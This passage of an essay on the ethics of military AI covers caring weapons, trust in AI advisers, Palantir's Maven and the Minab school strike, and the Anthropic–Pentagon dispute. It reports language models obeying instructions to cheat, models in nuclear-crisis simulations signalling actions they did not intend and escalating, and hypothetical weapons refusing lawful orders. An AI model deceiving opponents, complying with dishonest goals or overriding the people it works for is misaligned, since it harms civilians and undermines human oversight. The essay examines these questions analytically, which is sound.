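| Moral receptiveness (Eggert) | Understanding, and wanting to do right | Not if it also wanted to do right |
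| Lower risk (Simpson and Müller, in favour of such weapons) | Neither | This defence would still depend only on the risk to civilians |

A weapon that cared would also create problems. It might refuse a lawful order out of sympathy for a man it had seen holding up his trousers. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that we face serious difficulties whether or not artificial agents are conscious. If they aren't, they may lack capacities such as empathy that people rely on in moral decisions. If they are, they may have moral standing themselves, and we would have to ask what right we had to make them obey us.

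Madock describes the result as a paradox. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can send the weapons into danger without worrying about them. But a machine that could reason morally as people do, and answer for its actions, would deserve the same consideration as a soldier. Once it was permissible to let such a machine decide whom to kill, there would be no point in sending it instead of a person.

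This assumes that whatever makes a machine fit to decide also gives it a claim to protection. If a functional account of mattering is correct, a machine could be fit to decide without having that claim. Children's lives could matter to a weapon that felt nothing and had no welfare, and an army could then send it into danger without wronging it. Purves and Jenkins would probably not let such a weapon decide whom to kill, because they doubt that anything with no life to lose can appreciate what it takes from the person it kills.

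## Whether AI judgements should guide human decisions to kill

When a machine only advises and a human commander gives the order, many objections to autonomous weapons no longer seem to apply. The commander can attack for the right reasons, acknowledge the people she attacks as people, and answer for their deaths. But an adviser that doesn't care whether children live could still do harm if she relies on it to do things that only a caring adviser would do.

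### Reliance and trust

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had stayed in bed one day, he might have annoyed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because he didn't walk for their benefit. On Baier's account, people who trust someone depend on that person's good will and give them some discretion over something that matters. Parents who trust a babysitter, for example, don't write instructions for every emergency. Karen Jones added in "Trust as an Affective Attitude" (1996) that people who trust someone are optimistic about that person's good will and competence, and expect them to be moved by the thought that others are counting on them.

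A commander can rely on the strike-assessment system as Kant's neighbours relied on him. If it has flagged every mapped school in a thousand tests, she can expect it to flag the next one, whether or not it cares. She needs something closer to trust if she also expects it to report things she hasn't asked about, such as a funeral in the playground of a closed school. System B did only what its instructions required, so it would probably not have reported the funeral. System A looked for children in places no map marked, so she would have better grounds for giving it some discretion.

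However, the good will Baier and Jones have in mind is towards the person who trusts. An adviser devoted to the commander might spare her bad news, or find the justification she seems to want. To protect the children, an adviser must care about them, even when this disappoints the commander.

### Accepting a moral verdict on someone's word

Philosophers disagree about whether people should accept moral verdicts even from good advisers. Nobody minds if someone looks up a train time, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. Hills thinks that people have strong reasons to work out moral questions for themselves when they can, because they need moral understanding to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. A commander who attacked because software judged the attack justified could offer a dead child's mother little justification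 beyond the software's approval.

Robert Hopkins pointed out in 2007 that this unease has two possible explanations. Another person's word may be unable to give us moral knowledge, or it may give us knowledge that we shouldn't base our decisions on. A better machine would help if the problem is that machines are often wrong, but even a perfect machine's verdict would not be enough if a commander ought to see for herself why an attack is justified.

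Jones defends accepting other people's moral verdicts in "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999). She describes Peter, who lives in a housing cooperative and is bad at noticing sexism. When the women he lives with object to an applicant, he can't see what they see. Jones thinks he should take their word for it, because they are better judges of sexism than he is. A commander who has slept for three hours may be in Peter's position. If she insists on seeing for herself why the playground matters, she may get it wrong.

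It is also easier to justify deferring to a machine that objects than to one that approves. If she accepts a mistaken approval, people die who should have lived. If she accepts a mistaken warning, she usually loses a truck, though she may sometimes lose the chance to stop a launcher.

She can often avoid deferring to the system's judgement. If the system points out the school and explains why it matters, she can understand the explanation and reach her own verdict. She still relies on the system to get the facts right and to list every relevant consideration, so its indifference could matter if it leads the system to leave something out.

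### When the machine is usually better

Suppose a machine judges correctly whether an attack is justified in 99% of familiar cases and 80% of unfamiliar ones, while a person does so in 95% of familiar cases and 90% of unfamiliar ones. If *u* is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, the machine is right in 0.99 − 0.19*u* of all cases and the person in 0.95 − 0.05*u*. These are equal when 0.14*u* = 0.04, so the person is right more often once more than about 29% of cases are unfamiliar.

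| Share of unfamiliar cases | Machine right (%) | Person right (%) | Machine decides familiar cases, person the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.1 | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| 29% | 93.5 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 92.5 | 94.5 |

Dividing the work gives the best result in every row, but only if somebody can tell which cases are unfamiliar. That can be hard, because a school that the records list as a barracks looks like a familiar case.

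The person may do better in unfamiliar cases because she cares about the people nearby, so she looks for them even when her instructions don't tell her to. If so, her concern is valuable because it makes her more reliable, and engineers could make up for its absence in the machine. If they raised the machine's figure for unfamiliar cases to 95%, it would do at least as well as the person in both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

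Someone who still wanted the person to decide would have to think that caring is a requirement in itself. If 10% of cases were unfamiliar, the improved machine would make 14 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the person would make 55. Anyone who insists on the person has to explain to the victims of the 41 additional mistakes why her concern justified letting her decide. But if the machine only advises, the commander might provide the concern and keep most of the machine's accuracy.

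How many wrongful attacks a commander stops depends on how she checks the machine's advice. Suppose the machine approves attacks in 20 of 100 unfamiliar cases where attacking would be wrong. If she examines each of the 20 independently and is right 90% of the time, she stops 18 attacks and lets 2 through. If she examines only half and approves the rest unread, she stops 9 and lets 11 through. If she and the machine both rely on the same outdated file, she may stop none.

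### Maven in the Iran war

The United States has used an AI system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, on a very large scale to advise on attacks. According to Al Jazeera, it combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones and intercepted signals. It moves each potential target through a digital pipeline, with coordinates, risk assessments and legal approvals attached, and recommends weapons. Operators can question it in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude. Air Force Times reports that Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. These drafts resemble the assessment in the strike example, except that asking for a justification invites reasons in favour of the strike.

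*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose the weapons during the war that began on 28 February 2026. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an exceedingly short time to check that a target is legitimate.

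Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans will always make the final decisions about what to shoot. That rules out autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show how much humans contribute to those decisions. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to identify people as possible targets. Al Jazeera cites reports that the system had an error rate of about 10% and that human review sometimes took only seconds.

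Nobody outside the Pentagon can say where Maven would fall in the worked example. Air Force Times cites figures published in 2024 that put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and at less than 30% in bad conditions. These figures are old and don't measure its moral judgement. Better ones may be hard to get. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is true, even the military can't compare the mistakes it makes with and without AI.

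### What is known about Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, though other counts differ. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November, so what is known comes mostly from unnamed officials.

They have consistently described outdated intelligence. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. In March, the New York Times (2026) reported that officers had created the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. That month, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed people.

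Later reports described missed chances to correct the data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts what sources told CNN, that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The strike's planners missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems didn't share information.

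In Bloomberg's account, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), AI played a larger part. People involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

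The best-supported explanation is therefore that people acted on old records they should have checked. Maven may have passed the error on, or made people less inclined to look for it, but no published finding establishes either. Armed forces also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

If these accounts are right, a system that cared deeply about children would have had no reason to object to attacking a building recorded as a barracks, unless its concern led it to ask how old the record was. Most of the people involved presumably cared about children too, but their concern did not protect children they didn't know were there.

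Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The duty to take them doesn't depend on who or what draws up the list. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI could produce the same errors faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

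### Feeling the weight of a decision

The political theorist Elke Schwarz denies that a computational system has any concept of what a human life means, and thinks that a moral decision-maker must "feel the weight" of a difficult decision. She told Al Jazeera that pretending a machine can be a moral decision-maker abdicates a uniquely human task. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) bases this view on the meaning of responsibility, a word she traces to the Latin for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering to the people an action affects and regarding them as humans, not as data points. She criticizes debates about "responsible AI" for concentrating on legal compliance, since a lawful act can still be wrong.

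Feeling the weight of a decision might make people check more carefully. But dread can also exhaust them or make them avoid thinking about what they are doing. Someone who has approved 200 strikes may also feel very little about the next. If Schwarz meant only that feeling this weight makes people check, a machine that always checked would do just as well.

Her argument about responsibility goes further, because it would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. On this view, whoever orders a death owes the people affected an answer, and can't give one if the death was only an entry on a list. This demand applies to the commander, but it doesn't obviously extend to every source of information the commander uses, since nobody expects a map or a satellite to feel the weight of an attack.

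Schwarz has separate objections to AI advisers. One is about reliability: she thinks language models shouldn't be used for targeting because they will inevitably invent things and contribute to civilian harm. She also thinks that moral deliberation takes time, and that militaries are sacrificing it for speed and scale. This second objection is more serious for a commander who hopes to supply the concern that her adviser lacks. If the system reduces hours of work to seconds and she has to keep up, she may give every order herself without feeling its moral weight.

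Defenders of military AI reply that civilians care more about surviving than about what the commander feels. Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine doesn't need to shoot first when it is uncertain, because it has no life to protect. Minab supports a version of this argument for AI advisers. If the Los Angeles Times report is right, a program that cared about no one might have saved the school by comparing the analyst's note with the target list.

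Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Schwarz doubts that a military that wants to speed up its violence would adopt a system that told it to stop. Al Jazeera cites a report by The Intercept that the Pentagon had cut its centre for protecting civilians from 40 staff to nine, while using AI tools to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. Machines could probably help armies spare more civilians, but there is little evidence so far that armies are using them that way.

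### Delegation and dishonesty

Using a machine may also change how a person behaves. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published 13 studies of this in *Nature* in 2025, with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves.

Other participants had a machine report for them. When they had to give it explicit rules about what to report, about 75% were honest. When they only had to choose a goal for it, somewhere between accuracy and profit, they could get it to lie without telling it to, and only 12% to 16% were honest.

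The researchers also gave instructions to language models and human assistants. The models were much more likely than the humans to obey instructions to cheat completely. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat on the task reduced their cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

The result bears on how a headquarters uses its adviser, although lying about a die roll for a little money is very different from approving an air strike, and soldiers work under laws and orders that these participants didn't have. Feldstein says that militaries currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An officer who sets that goal never has to say that a doubtful building should count as a barracks. If the system treats it as one, she may feel less responsible than if she had relabelled it herself.

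This is one way an adviser's indifference could matter even though a person is in charge. A human analyst with scruples might refuse to relabel the building, and the officer would then have to defend her request. An adviser that merely obeyed wouldn't make her defend it. A firm rule against changing labels without evidence would give the people inside some of the same protection even if the adviser didn't care about them, but only in the situations the rule covers.

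### Nuclear crises played by language models

The strategist Kenneth Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled actions they did not intend to take. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

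*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) states that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Some press reports give the same figure for the actual use of nuclear weapons. All-out strategic attacks occurred but were rare. Payne (2026) discusses the results in the essay *Shall we play a game?* and remarks on how little horror the models expressed at the prospect of nuclear war.

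Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such experiments have led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. The results don't show that the models would be indifferent to real deaths, since nobody could die in the simulation. The models may also have imitated how such leaders behave in fiction and strategic theory.

The simulation could still be a warning about the models' advice. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use such models to advise strategists and shape their discussions. Suppose a president asks a model for five possible responses to an invasion, and all five are ways to escalate. She can choose freely among them, but none offers a concession. Seidman described people who leave harmful options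 off their lists because they care about something. An AI adviser could instead leave off the option that would save the most lives, and the president might not notice.

Her staff could test for this by asking several human and AI advisers for independent lists, or by requiring every list to include a way of backing down. They would need to do this in realistic exercises, because a model's answers about nuclear war in a calm conversation may differ from its recommendations under pressure.

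### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude in Maven but refused to let it be used for fully autonomous weapons. Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents* explains that the company had signed a $200 million contract in 2025 and would not remove its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

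Bloomberg's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February 2026 that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". His stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that today's best AI systems were not reliable enough for them, and that without proper oversight such weapons couldn't be counted on to show the judgement of trained troops. He also accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. He would not have made that offer if he thought that only a being that cares may decide to kill.

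The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*. The company sued on 9 March. The courts have since reached different conclusions about two designations made under different rules:

- **California, 28 August.** A federal judge found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports.
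- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that this lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

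The majority in Washington considered what might happen if a supplier built its own values into a system, though neither court had to decide whether machines can understand or care. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. A military that wants to rely on a tool has reason to worry about this, and it would have the same worry about an adviser that really cared about civilians.

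### The Catholic scholars and the United Nations

Fourteen Catholic theologians and ethicists supported Anthropic in a court brief on different grounds. One of them, Charles Camosy, told Catholic University of America that decisions with lethal consequences require genuine moral agency and accountability. He said the just war tradition requires human beings to bear responsibility for the killing, which algorithms can't do. He doubts that fighting by autonomous drones should be called war.

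Making the machine more reliable would not resolve this objection. Making it care would do so only if it could also be morally responsible, so the brief doesn't rest only on the machine's inability to care. The scholars' argument is therefore close to Schwarz's, and neither rules out a machine that advises a commander who truly decides.

Governments have not settled on either kind of ground. At the UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed only to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

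The drafters could appeal to both kinds of ground. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict. Better engineering could make a weapon reliable enough to be allowed under that rule. The Red Cross also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly for ethical reasons about humanity. A state that accepted the second ban because machines can't care or take responsibility would have no reason to lift it just because the weapons became more accurate.

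Rules on autonomous weapons may not cover systems like Maven, in which a person gives the order. A state could comply with a ban by having an officer approve each target, even if she had only a few seconds for each. To prevent this, the ban's drafters would have to specify what the officer must know, how much time she must have, and whether she can refuse without being punished for slowing the attack.
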